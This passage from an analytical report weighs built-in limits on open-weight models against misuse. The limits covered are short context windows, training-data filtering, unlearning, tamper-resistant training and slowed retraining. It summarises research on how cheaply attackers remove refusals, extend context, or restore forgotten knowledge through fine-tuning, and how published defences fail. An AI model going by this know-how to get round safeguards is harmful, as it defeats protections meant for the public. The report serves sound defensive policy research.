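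Data adds little to the cost, because Gao's team and Zhang's team both released theirs. The cost of skill is harder to estimate. Someone who can follow a tutorial can remove refusals from a small model, but training on very long texts requires knowing how to split each text across several processors and how to notice when something has gone wrong.

The formula's largest omission is memory. Many of the biggest open models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token. N includes only that fraction, so the number of operations can stay modest even for a model with a trillion parameters. But the processors still have to hold every weight, and full training typically needs about 16 bytes for each one. A trillion parameters would fill 200 H100s before any training data was loaded. LoRA needs considerably less memory, though the frozen weights still take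 up space. For the largest models, finding the hardware may be a bigger obstacle than paying for it. SemiAnalysis found in early 2026 that renting even 64 H100s was difficult, with half the providers it asked sold out.

### One person pays

An attacker only has to pay these costs if nobody else already has. LMSYS Org, Gradient, Zhang's team and Gao's team all published their extended weights, and anyone who downloads them pays nothing for the training. If a thousand people use a version that cost $7,800 to make, the cost comes to $7.80 each. Sharing also spreads the cost of removing refusals, but that cost was already close to zero. Sharing therefore removes most of the difference in cost between extending a context window and removing refusals.

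Who shares the modified model also matters. People who publish a model without refusals usually know they are releasing it without a safeguard, and a hosting site could decide to take it down. Universities and companies make long-context versions of popular models, normally as a public service, and hosts have no safety reason to remove them. An attacker can download one of these versions and then remove its refusals for a few dollars. A developer could forbid extensions in the licence, but this would mostly deter people who comply with licences.

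Sharing an extension helps less when a new model comes out, because each extension fits one model and somebody has to pay for a new one. A group with unusual needs may also find no suitable version. The wait for a new extension could help a developer who only needed the limit to hold for a few months, but with Llama 3 the wait was under two weeks.

Developers can make a context limit harder to undo by choosing a design that extends poorly to longer contexts or uses no full attention. Those designs would also hinder the outside teams whose work an attacker could otherwise download for free. If a model is popular and Llama-like, an attacker can usually wait for legitimate users to extend it, because the models they most want to extend are also the ones most worth misusing.

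## What a short context prevents, and what outside memory restores

An attacker may not need to lengthen a model's context, because some harmful tasks fit inside a short window and, for longer ones, software outside the model can store whatever doesn't fit. This counts against the second premise of the case for a context limit, that a short window seriously hinders the kinds of misuse that matter most.

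Nearly all the evidence comes from harmless tasks, such as fixing software bugs and answering questions about novels, and most of it comes from tests with fairly large context windows. The shortest windows in the main agent experiments held 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, four to eight times the 4,096 that a cautious developer might choose.

### Misuse that fits in a few thousand tokens

A 200-word scam email takes about 270 tokens, and the instructions and some details about the victim might take a few hundred more. A fraudster who wants 100,000 such emails can make 100,000 separate requests, and no request has to include the other emails. Propaganda posts and abusive messages can be generated separately too. A scam conversation that runs for weeks builds up a longer history, but the fraudster's software can send the model a short profile of the victim and only the latest messages.

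Answers to technical questions are longer, but many still fit in a short context. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested six leading closed models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). All six stopped improving within 16,000 tokens, and raising the allowance to 10 million added only 0.3 points on average. Questions about dangerous biology may behave similarly when the answer depends on what the model already knows. If so, a 16,000-token window would barely affect the answers, and a developer who wanted to prevent them would have to keep the knowledge out of the model.

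Even some multi-step misuse needs little context. AgentHarm is a benchmark of harmful tasks, including fraud and disinformation, in which a model must call simulated tools in the right order. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) took the easiest versions, which come with step-by-step instructions, and padded them with up to 200,000 tokens of other text. They chose tasks that every tested model could solve without padding, and most models did worse as the text grew. They don't report how many tokens the unpadded tasks take, so a 4,096-token window might be too small for some.

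### Room to think

A model's reasoning also takes up space in the context window, so a short window can weaken an answer even when the question and answer are both brief.

*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) measured the effect of thinking length on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. The open-weight DeepSeek-R1-32B solved 37.8% of them with 2,000 tokens of thinking, 46.5% with 4,000 and 53.8% with 8,000. Additional tokens helped less as the total grew, and accuracy at 4,000 tokens was 86% of that at 8,000.

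Current models think for longer. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 16,000 thinking tokens per model call, about four times what a 4,096-token window can hold. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) allows up to 131,072 tokens of reasoning and answer for one mathematics or programming problem. Models don't always use their full allowance, but a 4,096-token window would cut off much of the thinking that a 2026 model normally does. This might make the model noticeably worse at dangerous problems that require reasoning rather than recall. There seems to be no published test of how a model trained to think at length performs in such a small window.

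### How many tokens long work takes

Autonomous work uses far more text. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take. It used 211 software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, and 78 of AISI's own hacking tasks. Its rough figures are thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. The fitted curve is shallower than these figures, implying that a task sixty times as long needs at most about sixty times as many tokens.

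No model completed "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated 20-hour attack on a company network, with an allowance of less than 30 million tokens. On the shorter hacking tasks, raising the allowance from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of the tasks that the best models could complete with 80% reliability from about two hours to 14. A run with the 50-million-token limit cost only about $10 on average, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

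These figures count every token a model processes during a task, so they are weaker support for a context limit than they appear. No model has a window of 30 million tokens, so AISI used compaction, in which software replaced the earlier steps with a summary written by the model whenever the running context passed 130,000 tokens. Even an agent with a long window therefore loses its exact record of earlier work several times during a long attack.

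The totals also count the same text many times, because an agent normally rereads its whole context before each step. Suppose that each step adds 2,000 tokens. The context reaches 130,000 tokens after 65 steps, by which time the model has processed

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 65) = 4.3 million tokens

A run of 30 million tokens then consists of about seven such stretches, which contain roughly 900,000 tokens of distinct text. An agent with a 4,096-token window would have to clear its context at least 220 times, rather than about seven, to get through the same text.

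Each summary may drop a detail that matters later. If a detail had a 99% chance of surviving each summary, it would survive seven summaries 93% of the time and 220 summaries only 11% of the time. The 2,000 tokens and the 99% are invented for illustration, but they show how a short window could hurt long work without making it impossible. Software can avoid this loss by saving important details in a file that nobody rewrites.

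### The same model with a short and a long window

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*. They gave Seed-OSS-36B, an open-weight model from ByteDance, context windows of 32,768 and 327,680 tokens. The model answered 150 research questions by searching a fixed collection of web pages, and tried to fix 500 real software bugs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark.

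They also tried two ways of working within the short window. In the simpler one, the model summarises its work whenever the window fills up. In the other, which they call folding, the model can open a separate branch for part of the task. When the model finishes the branch, the software removes everything in it except a short report of the result. Each method could use up to ten short windows in turn, which together equalled the long window.

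The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, before and after the team trained the model on similar tasks with reinforcement learning.

| Setup | Research, before | Research, after | Coding, before | Coding, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short window | 28.6 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 48.0 |
| Short window with summaries | 38.6 | 52.7 | 48.8 | 55.0 |
| Short window with folding | 42.0 | 56.7 | 49.2 | 56.4 |
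| Long window | 47.8 | 54.0 | 55.2 | 57.4 |

Before training, the model solved 40% fewer research questions and 21% fewer coding tasks with the short window than with the long one. With the short window, it made 3.8 tool calls per research question, compared with 10.8 with the long one, which suggests that it often filled the short window early. Summaries recovered about half of the loss on both kinds of task. Folding recovered about 70% of the loss on research and about half on coding.

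After training, the folding agent with the short window did about as well as an agent with the long window. Training that also penalised the model for cluttering its main context raised the folding agent's scores to 62.0% on research and 58.0% on coding. Its eight-point lead over the long window on research may not carry over to other work, because it amounts to only 12 of 150 questions and the training questions came from the same benchmark as the test questions. Still, training on just 680 research tasks and 740 coding tasks was enough to make up for a tenfold difference in window size.

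An attacker who can train a model can either lengthen its context window or teach it to work within a short one. With only downloaded software, an attacker would recover just part of the capability lost to the short window.

### Keeping the text outside the model

Outside memory can be very simple. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) deleted only the old tool outputs from a coding agent's context. On SWE-bench Verified, this cost half as much as keeping everything and solved as many tasks as using summaries, and sometimes slightly more. This suggests that an agent no longer needs much of the text it accumulates.

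Other methods deal with inputs that are too long from the start:

- **Retrieval** uses a search engine to find relevant passages and puts only those in the window. It works well if a few passages contain the answer and the search terms match them.
- **Summarising** has the model read the text in pieces and condense each one. The model may discard a detail before it knows that the detail matters.
- **Files** keep the full text on disk, where the model can search it and open parts of it.
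- **Recursive language models** divide the work among several model calls, using code that the model writes itself.

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that stores the input as a variable in a programming environment. The main model receives only the input's length and a short extract. It writes code that cuts the text into pieces, calls a model on each piece and saves the answers in other variables. For example, it could count the complaints among 1,000 customer letters without reading them itself, by writing a loop that calls a model on each letter and adds up the answers.

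The team compared these methods on four harmless tasks. The scores below are for Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open-weight model:

| Method | Questions about code (23,000 to 4.2 million tokens) | Research across 1,000 documents (6 to 11 million) | Counting categories (131,000) | Comparing pairs of entries (32,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the window | 20.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Retrieval | 24.0 | 12.7 | 38.0 | 0.3 |
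| Summaries | 50.0 | 38.0 | 44.1 | 0.3 |
| Files | 40.0 | 58.0 | 24.0 | 2.1 |
| Recursive calls | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |

Many of the code and research inputs were too long for the model's context window, which is why the model scored so badly when given the text directly. The retrieval agent also received the code inputs directly, so the same overflow partly explains its low score on that task.

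Outside memory restores much less when the answer depends on nearly every line of the text. Comparing pairs of entries is the extreme case, and only recursive calls improved results much. A long window didn't help, since the model scored 0.1 even though the whole 32,000-token input fit easily.

The closed model GPT-5 used the same methods better. With recursive calls it scored 91.3 on the research task and 58.0 on the pairs, and a coding agent that read from files scored 94.0 on the research task. Qwen3-Coder's code contained far more syntax errors, and these multiplied when its calls made further calls. Its score on the code questions fell from 66.0 with no such calls to 44.0 with three levels of them. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reran the experiments with two other open-weight models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and also found that deeper recursion led to redundant calls, long delays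 and runaway token use. Attackers with weaker models will therefore recover less of the ability that a short context removes.

Recursive calls can also partly make up for limited space for reasoning. On a benchmark of long reasoning problems, they raised GPT-5.2's score from 38.7% to 50.6%, and adding hints about how to divide the problems raised it to 65.6%. But some chains of reasoning are hard to divide, and the gains were uneven. Without hints, the score on chess problems rose from 36.6% to 93.0%, while the score on mathematics fell from 26.0% to 5.6%.

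All these models had large windows (GPT-5's holds 272,000 tokens), so the main model and its helpers had plenty of room for their share of the work. The experiments show that a model can handle inputs far longer than its window, but not how well it would do so with a window of a few thousand tokens.

### Smaller windows and smaller models

Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) came closer to that in *MEMENTO*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to answer questions about books of up to 2.5 million tokens while never holding more than 20,000 in its context window. The model searches the book, reads passages and writes notes on its findings, its mistakes and what to do next. When the window fills up, the software clears older work and keeps the notes. If the model's confidence in its answer is low, the software returns it to an earlier note to try again.

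On 4,708 questions, the model's accuracy rose from 36.9% to 67.8%. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model about a hundred times larger, scored 74.3% with each book in its million-token window. But better memory accounts for less than half of the small model's gain, because it scored 55.0% when the team trained it on the same task but gave it only one window per question.

The untrained models were poor at taking notes. GPT-5.5 wrote none on a test of 337 questions, and GLM-5.3 produced no valid notes in 12,000 trial runs. GPT-5.5 scored 13.1% with this software, compared with 56.7% when it had the whole book. GLM-5.3 scored 69.3%, probably because it could find many answers by searching, without notes. AISI avoided the problem by having software trigger the summaries, so the model didn't have to decide when to write one.

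Running GLM-5.3 with the search software cost $448 for the full set of questions, about a third of the $1,270 it cost to put whole books in the context window, and accuracy was five points lower. An attacker who uses search to work around a short window may therefore spend less than one who uses a long window.

*AgentFold* (2025) describes the agent with the smallest working context, a web-research agent trained to condense its own history as it works. Its context stayed at about 7,000 tokens during long tasks, although the underlying model could hold 128,000. Such an agent might just fit in an 8,192-token window, but it would not fit in a 4,096-token one.

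If each step adds 500 tokens, a 4,096-token window is full after eight steps, and sooner in practice because instructions, tool descriptions and notes also take up space. A single long error message could fill it. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab point out that software could in principle store the list of steps outside the window too, but the model still needs space to think about the next one. A limit this low would probably hurt autonomous work much more than the 32,768-token results suggest.

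Capping a capable 2026 model's window in its settings and running the usual agent benchmarks would be a cheap way to find out.

### What legitimate users would lose

Lawful users would also face the losses that Sun and colleagues measured in research and coding. With a 4,096-token limit, the model would lose the beginning of a long conversation, and people couldn't paste in a whole scientific paper. Nine in ten of the books that Zhang, Hwang and colleagues used are longer than 51,000 tokens.

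Lawful users can use the same outside memory as attackers. Many chat products already search documents for the user, so some people would hardly notice a short context. But the best results came from models that researchers had trained for one kind of work. An attacker with a single purpose could justify that training more easily than a small business that needs a model to both read contracts and fix its website.

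A context limit might hinder attackers more than defenders in computer security. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger token budgets raised agents' success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but brought no meaningful improvement on a test in which agents investigate attacks using security logs. However, the researchers varied the total token budget rather than the context window, and a defender with a very short window might struggle to read the logs at all.

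A mild limit would harm users much less. Hadeliya and colleagues found that two models with advertised windows of one and two million tokens lost more than half of their performance by 100,000 or 200,000 tokens. Capping such models at 100,000 tokens would therefore take little away from users, but Sun and colleagues' results suggest that it would also do little to hinder attackers.

A shorter window would make the unmodified model somewhat safer to use, because long inputs can weaken refusals. *LongSafety* (2025) tested 16 models on long-context tasks, and most gave safe responses less than 55% of the time. This benefit matters little against someone who has the weights and can train the refusals away.

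### Which harms a limit would hinder

A context limit wouldn't hinder fraud, propaganda, harassment or answers that rely on what the model learned in training. A very low limit might weaken answers that need long reasoning. Context limits would hinder long autonomous work most, but how much depends on whether the model could otherwise do the work.

Weaker models often fail for reasons other than a short context. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that regularly ran out of tokens on Cybench, yet hardly improved when given many more. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) found that smaller open-weight models, including Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, solved many more command-line tasks as their token budgets grew, but levelled off well below the stronger GLM 5.1. Limiting the context window of a model that already fails at long tasks would prevent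 little misuse. The limit could matter for a model like Kimi K3, which has sometimes finished a simulated network attack.

Network intrusion is also fairly well suited to outside memory. Passwords, machine names and failed attempts all fit in short notes, and an agent that forgets what is on a machine can look again. But repeated checks take time and may alert the defenders. An agent with a short window would probably be slower, easier to detect and less reliable, which could be a serious handicap unless the target company is careless about security.

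Searching a large codebase for flaws divides easily into separate calls, one for each file. This would miss flaws that arise from interactions between distant parts of the program, where a long window should help most. Similarly, when combining the findings of many scientific papers, retrieval can find a fact that one paper states outright, but a conclusion that depends on comparing every paper with every other is much harder to reach with outside memory. The low scores on pairs of entries suggest that many models can't reach it with a long window either.

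A person can also supply the missing memory by keeping notes and pasting the relevant ones into each new session. This would take time, but it would restore much of what a skilled attacker needs from an assistant. It wouldn't help someone who wants hundreds of agents to work unattended, so large-scale autonomous hacking with a strong model is the misuse that a context limit is most likely to hinder. Even then, a limit of 32,000 tokens would probably do little against attackers who can train the model to manage its own context.

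## Other limits built into a model

An attacker can lengthen a model's short context window with ordinary long documents and a few hundred to a few thousand dollars of computing. Developers can also limit a model by leaving a dangerous subject out of the training data, training the finished model to forget it, making the weights hard to retrain, or releasing only a small version. Researchers acting as attackers have undone some of these limits in under a hundred training steps. The most durable limit so far depends on withholding training text that is hard to obtain, whereas text for lengthening a context window is widely available.

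### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on the same data with documents about dangerous biology filtered out. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. Because the models differed only in their data, the researchers could attribute any gap in knowledge to the filtering.

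The researchers targeted the knowledge tested by WMDP-Bio, a set of about 1,200 multiple-choice questions, rather than truly dangerous material. Experts wrote the questions to cover biology that is harmless in itself but that someone would need before attempting to build a weapon. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

The filter worked in two stages:

1. Software searched each document for about 6,000 specialist terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, over 90% of the total, went straight into the training set.
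2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the rest and estimated how likely each was to contain the targeted knowledge. The software removed those above a threshold.

The classifier needed less than 1% as many operations as training the model. The team also tried a cruder "strong filter" that skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search caught. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in the final phase, when developers train a model on their best data. The "weak filter" used only the word search in the main phase, then both the word search and the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 5.0%.

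Both filters brought scores on WMDP-Bio close to the level of random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues report no loss of ability in unrelated subjects, but EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account by the research group that led the training, says the strong filter slightly lowered scores on MMLU, the general exam. Even so, discarding nearly a tenth of the documents, many of them harmless, reduced general ability surprisingly little.

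### How well the filter held

The team then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific papers, the same collection from which experts had drawn the test questions. The filtered models improved but still scored clearly below the unfiltered one. EleutherAI calls a model tamper-resistant if its score remains below the unfiltered model's after the attack, so a resistant model may still have learned a good deal.

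For comparison, the team protected an unfiltered model with circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations when it starts to process a forbidden subject. A small amount of the same fine-tuning brought the model's score back to normal. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles also undid this protection, but did not change the filtered models' scores. The filter therefore protects against people who have no relevant data, including those who weaken a safeguard by accident.

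The filtered models resisted less well in one test, where an attack on their internal activations raised their scores on the multiple-choice questions. The attack failed when the test hid the answer options, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it improved the models' guessing rather than giving them the biology knowledge they lacked.

The main reason for caution is that the models are small, have no instruction training and were tested only on multiple-choice questions. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model reached about 50% on WMDP-Bio. Even the smallest Llama model in the safety-gap experiments scored higher than that on a similar test, so the filter kept a modest amount of knowledge out of the model. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each document, would need much heavier filtering.

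### Cheap computing, expensive data

The formula used earlier for the cost of extending a context also gives the cost of this attack. Leaving out attention, which adds little at short lengths, the number of operations is:

6 × 6.9 billion parameters × 305 million tokens = 1.3 × 10^19

One H100 could do that in about nine hours, for $25. The 40-billion-token context extension of an 8-billion-parameter model would cost about 300 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues say their attack ran for more steps than those in comparable studies, but concede it is still small in absolute terms. Anyone who can fine-tune a model for 100 steps can probably fine-tune it for several thousand steps.

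O'Brien and colleagues' case for the filter therefore depends on how hard it is to obtain harmful training data. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and the researchers could use them freely because the content is fairly harmless. An attacker who wanted truly dangerous knowledge would need the expertise to find and select the right texts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this could cost tens of thousands of dollars, though they admit that nobody knows how much effort a useful dataset would require.

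Lengthening a context window takes far more computing than the attack on the filter did, but almost any long text will serve as training data, and Gao's team has already published a suitable collection. An attacker can buy computing from dozens of companies without explaining what it is for, while expert help with dangerous biology is much harder to buy. A filter is therefore the more promising limit where the missing knowledge is scarce, even though retraining a filtered model costs almost nothing.

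### When the answer is in the prompt

Filtering training data limits what a model knows, but the model can still use information in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a question about each of 1,000 scientific abstracts. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract.

The filtered models scored close to guessing without the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included it. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstract, but this protection disappeared once the team also fine-tuned the model. None of the defences they tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

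A short context window wouldn't have stopped this. An abstract of 250 words takes about 330 tokens, so ten of them would fit in a 4,096-token window with room for a question and a brief answer. The filtered models probably had an even shorter window, because they share the architecture of Pythia 6.9B, an earlier open model whose developers trained it on sequences of 2,048 tokens.

However, the test conditions were unusually favorable to the model. EleutherAI compares them to a search tool that always returns exactly the right passage and nothing misleading. A real user would have to find the passage first, and a complicated task might need many of them. A model without the background knowledge may also need more text than one that has it, because the user has to supply definitions and basic methods as well as the fact in question. A 6,000-word paper takes about 8,000 tokens, about twice what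 a 4,096-token window holds.

A filter and a short window might therefore reinforce each other on work that requires combining many sources. Casper and colleagues think expertise probably helps a model search, as it does a person, but they know of no test that compares large models with and without knowledge of a field on realistic tasks with search tools. However, an attacker could get around the window limit with retrieval software or pay to lengthen the window, so adding the limit to a filtered model would raise the attacker's costs by at most the price of a context extension.

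A short context window would also hinder people with good reasons to work on the filtered subject. EleutherAI points out that giving a filtered model the relevant papers is a convenient way to let trusted biologists use it, and a short window would make this harder.

### Subjects that filtering doesn't suit

Filtering has worked much less well against bad behaviour than against dangerous knowledge. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to prompt into giving harmful answers than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of these models and found that they didn't consistently resist fine-tuning either. They speculate that filtering works better on scientific knowledge because that knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, while rudeness or obedience requires no precise knowledge. A model can learn to write an abusive message from almost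 any sample of human conversation.

A filter therefore does not prevent fraud, propaganda or harassment, and neither does a context limit. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can separate the knowledge needed to attack a computer system from the knowledge needed to defend it, since the two overlap heavily. A developer worried about both biology and autonomous hacking might want a filter for the first and a context limit for the second, because each may work where the other is weakest.

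The details of a filter also seem to matter. Casper and colleagues suggest that they may explain why filtering failed on gpt-oss, but developers rarely publish how much data they removed, so it is difficult to tell whether the filter was poor or filtering itself doesn't work. From the results so far, they conclude that filtering can have a lasting effect when it removes the data for a whole scientific field, but not when it removes only a narrow topic.

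Casper and colleagues' evidence on narrow topics comes from Evo 2, an open biological model trained on genetic sequences instead of English text. Its developers excluded some data as a precaution. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning could in some cases quickly recover the excluded knowledge. A narrow exclusion might resist fine-tuning better or worse in a language model, so it needs to be tested there separately.

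### Making a trained model forget

Filtering requires a developer to decide what to leave out of the training data before training begins. Unlearning trains a finished model to do badly on a chosen subject, which costs far less than training a new model. It is unclear whether unlearning removes the knowledge or only stops the model from showing it.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* compares nine kinds of unlearning or related training by testing how quickly further training restores biology knowledge in versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The models initially scored between 20% and 34% on WMDP-Bio. The researchers tried several training speeds, and at a middling speed every model returned to above 60% after an average of 30 to 90 steps, depending on the method.

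Relearning a subject from nothing shouldn't be that quick, so most of the knowledge was probably still in the weights, and the retraining only made it accessible again. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes unlearning as obscuring knowledge rather than removing it, and cites work that broke leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to the forgotten subject.

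Some researchers have proposed teaching a model false information about dangerous procedures, so that a user who gets past its refusals receives a wrong answer. Casper and colleagues report that such edits don't yet generalise reliably and can disturb related beliefs. Developers would also need to avoid misleading lawful users, who may ask about the same subjects for good reasons.

A context limit falls somewhere between filtering and unlearning. Much of the ability to read long texts seems to be in the weights already, as with unlearning, but a model still needs billions of tokens of training to use a long window well.

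### Training against tampering

Developers can also train a model to resist later attempts to fine-tune it for harm. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues published the best-known method, TAR. During training, TAR repeatedly fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model for harm, checks how harmful the copy has become, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would work less well. A second training objective keeps the model useful for ordinary requests.

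TAR did better than most in the comparison above, but its apparent strength depended on the attack's training speed. A developer who tried only the slowest speed would have concluded that the defence worked, because the score rose only from 29% to 31% after 510 steps. At the next speed it reached 61% after an average of 126 steps, and at a faster one it reached 64% after 66.

This helps explain why outside tests put the limit of such defences at several hundred steps of hostile training, while papers on the defences, as Casper and colleagues found, often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples. The defences that last longer tend to reduce a model's general knowledge and fluency. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their experiments partly because earlier tests had found both problems.

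Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TamperBench*, a common test to replace this patchwork. They applied nine kinds of tampering, from innocent fine-tuning to deliberate attacks, to 21 open-weight models. For each pairing of model and attack, their software tried 40 settings and kept the one whose answers scored as most harmful on a scale from 0 to 1.

A setting counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This kept the worst results from including models that agreed to everything but were too damaged to help anyone. Even with this condition, at least one attack pushed each of the 21 models above 0.74.

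Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B with published defences, including TAR. Hossain and colleagues used the weights that the defences' developers had released, so errors in reproducing the defences can't explain the failures. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that simple attacks could defeat two defences of this kind without retraining.

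TamperBench measures whether a model agrees to harmful requests and answers them convincingly. Its results are strong evidence that developers can't yet train refusals that survive changes to the weights. Hossain and colleagues say their software could also test models that lack dangerous knowledge, but they did not focus on those models, and their attacks don't try to restore a missing skill such as reading long texts. No equivalent benchmark exists for context limits. One could be built the same way, with many attacks, a search over settings for each, and a check that the attacked model still works.

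### Slowing retraining down

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* asks whether a developer could make retraining slow by mathematical design. Fine-tuning changes the weights in small steps, each chosen to reduce the model's error. If the error changes direction sharply as the weights move, large steps overshoot and training has to take tiny ones. For the fastest standard method of this type, on a well-behaved problem, the number of steps is at least:

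√(2 × L × distance² / ε) − 1

L measures the sharpest curvature of the error, distance is how far the weights have to move, and ε is the final error the attacker will tolerate. A developer can do little to increase the distance, because a trained model is usually already close to weights that suit a new task. The paper therefore concentrates on raising L.

Its method, SpecDef, enlarges part of a layer and adds a second layer that shrinks the result by the same factor. Suppose a single weight of 2 becomes a weight of 2,000 followed by a weight of 1/1,000. The product is still 2, so the output is the same. But a small change to the second weight alters the output 2,000 times as much as the same change to the original weight would have. If training minimises the squared error, L rises by a factor of 2,000², or 4 million, so by the formula the number of steps rises about 2,000-fold.

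Applying SpecDef to ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took under 15 seconds. In the paper's experiments, it slowed retraining when nobody tried to bypass it. It could protect against accidental damage to a model's safeguards, but anyone adapting the model for a lawful purpose faces the same delay.

The paper also proves that an attacker who understands the defence can restore fast training by adding parameters, and that the number needed grows only in proportion to the model's size. The proof covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing training, including SpecDef, so a more sophisticated version of the same idea would fail too. The paper concludes that a lasting defence has to do something other than control the speed of learning.

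Withholding data works differently, because faster training can't supply facts that are missing from the attacker's data. The result may also not apply to the designs Bertsch and colleagues studied that extend poorly to longer contexts. Extra training never brought the worst of them level with the Llama design. The weaker design seems to limit how well a model can eventually perform more than how quickly it improves, although an attacker could also change the design.

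### Smaller models and missing parts

Releasing only a small model is the least targeted limit. An attacker can't turn 8 billion parameters into 70 billion by fine-tuning, and training a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch would cost around $13 million at the prices used earlier. The safety-gap results suggest that the smaller model would also contain less knowledge about dangerous subjects. But it is worse at almost everything, which affects legitimate users as well as attackers.

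Size limits a model's general ability more than it limits any single skill. After training on long books, the 8-billion-parameter model in Zhang, Hwang and colleagues' experiments came within seven points of a model about a hundred times larger. An attacker with one narrow purpose might do something similar if good training data exist. An attacker can also download a larger model from another developer.

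A more selective approach would put certain abilities in a separate part of the model during pretraining and leave that part out of the release. Tse and colleagues report that researchers have demonstrated this only at small scale. If it worked on large models, a developer could keep the complete model for vetted users and publish a version without the separate part. Attackers would presumably try to train a replacement for the missing part, and how hard that was would again depend on whether they could get the data.

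Developers can also delay a model's release. The Chinese company Z.ai first let selected security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and released the full weights only after finishing its safety tests. The delay gives defenders a head start, but it does not limit what the model can do once the weights are public.

### What the 2026 surveys recommend

Tse and colleagues wrote their framework at Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, together with Z.ai. They call data filtering one of the most durable defences available, but want developers to combine it with others because it can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. They also recommend attacking a model before release, through fine-tuning and other kinds of tampering, and repeating the relevant tests after any material change to its data, architecture or tools.

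Their framework sorts models into three zones. Green-zone models can go straight to open release, yellow-zone models need additional safeguards and a restricted or gradual release, and developers should suspend the release of red-zone models. Danger thresholds should be set at a lower level of ability for open models than for closed ones, because nobody can monitor or withdraw an open model after release.

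Under these rules, a context limit alone would count little in a developer's favor. Tse and colleagues judge an open model by the most a well-resourced actor could get out of it through fine-tuning, and such an actor could afford to lengthen the window. The developer would have to test the model with a long context and base its decision on the result. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) had earlier proposed a similar principle, that developers should open advanced models only with credible evidence that the risks are under control.

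In their survey, Casper and colleagues set out 16 open problems for research. Besides better filters, they suggest applying tamper-resistant training for longer or during pretraining, and they ask for defences that still work when a model has search tools. They also call for routine tampering tests. When the survey appeared, they knew of only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. Thinking Machines has since published similar tests of Inkling.

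Neither the survey nor the framework lists short context windows as a safeguard. Both favour filtering, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because O'Brien and Casper led the *Deep Ignorance* experiments and are the survey's first two authors. Tse and colleagues cite the same experiments and thank Casper for his comments. No independent team has yet reported the same resistance in a model as large as those that worry governments.

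### The limits compared

The dollar figures below use the H100 price of $2.80 an hour. Except in the row on smaller models, they are for models of roughly 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Limit | Cost to restore | Evidence | Loss to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short trained length | $200 to $7,800, or nothing once someone shares the result | Many published extensions | Long documents, autonomous work and long reasoning |
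| Recurrent layers only | Perhaps $8,200 to $1.6 million | No direct test | Exact recall from long texts |
| Filtered pretraining data | $25 of computing restored part of the knowledge; the data might cost tens of thousands of dollars | Held for 10,000 steps in small models, but failed when the prompt contained the answer | The filtered subject, and perhaps a little general knowledge |
| Unlearning | Often under 100 training steps | Repeated failures in outside tests | The forgotten subject |
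| Tamper-resistant training | Up to several hundred training steps | Repeated failures in outside tests | Often some fluency and general knowledge |
| Slowed retraining | Extra parameters in proportion to the model's size | A mathematical proof and experiments | Easy adaptation to new uses |
| Smaller model | About $13 million to train a 70-billion-parameter model, or a free download of another developer's | Larger models score higher on tests of dangerous knowledge | Quality on almost every task |
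| Withheld module | Unknown | Small-scale demonstrations | The withheld ability |

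## Algorithmic progress, rival models and how long a limit lasts

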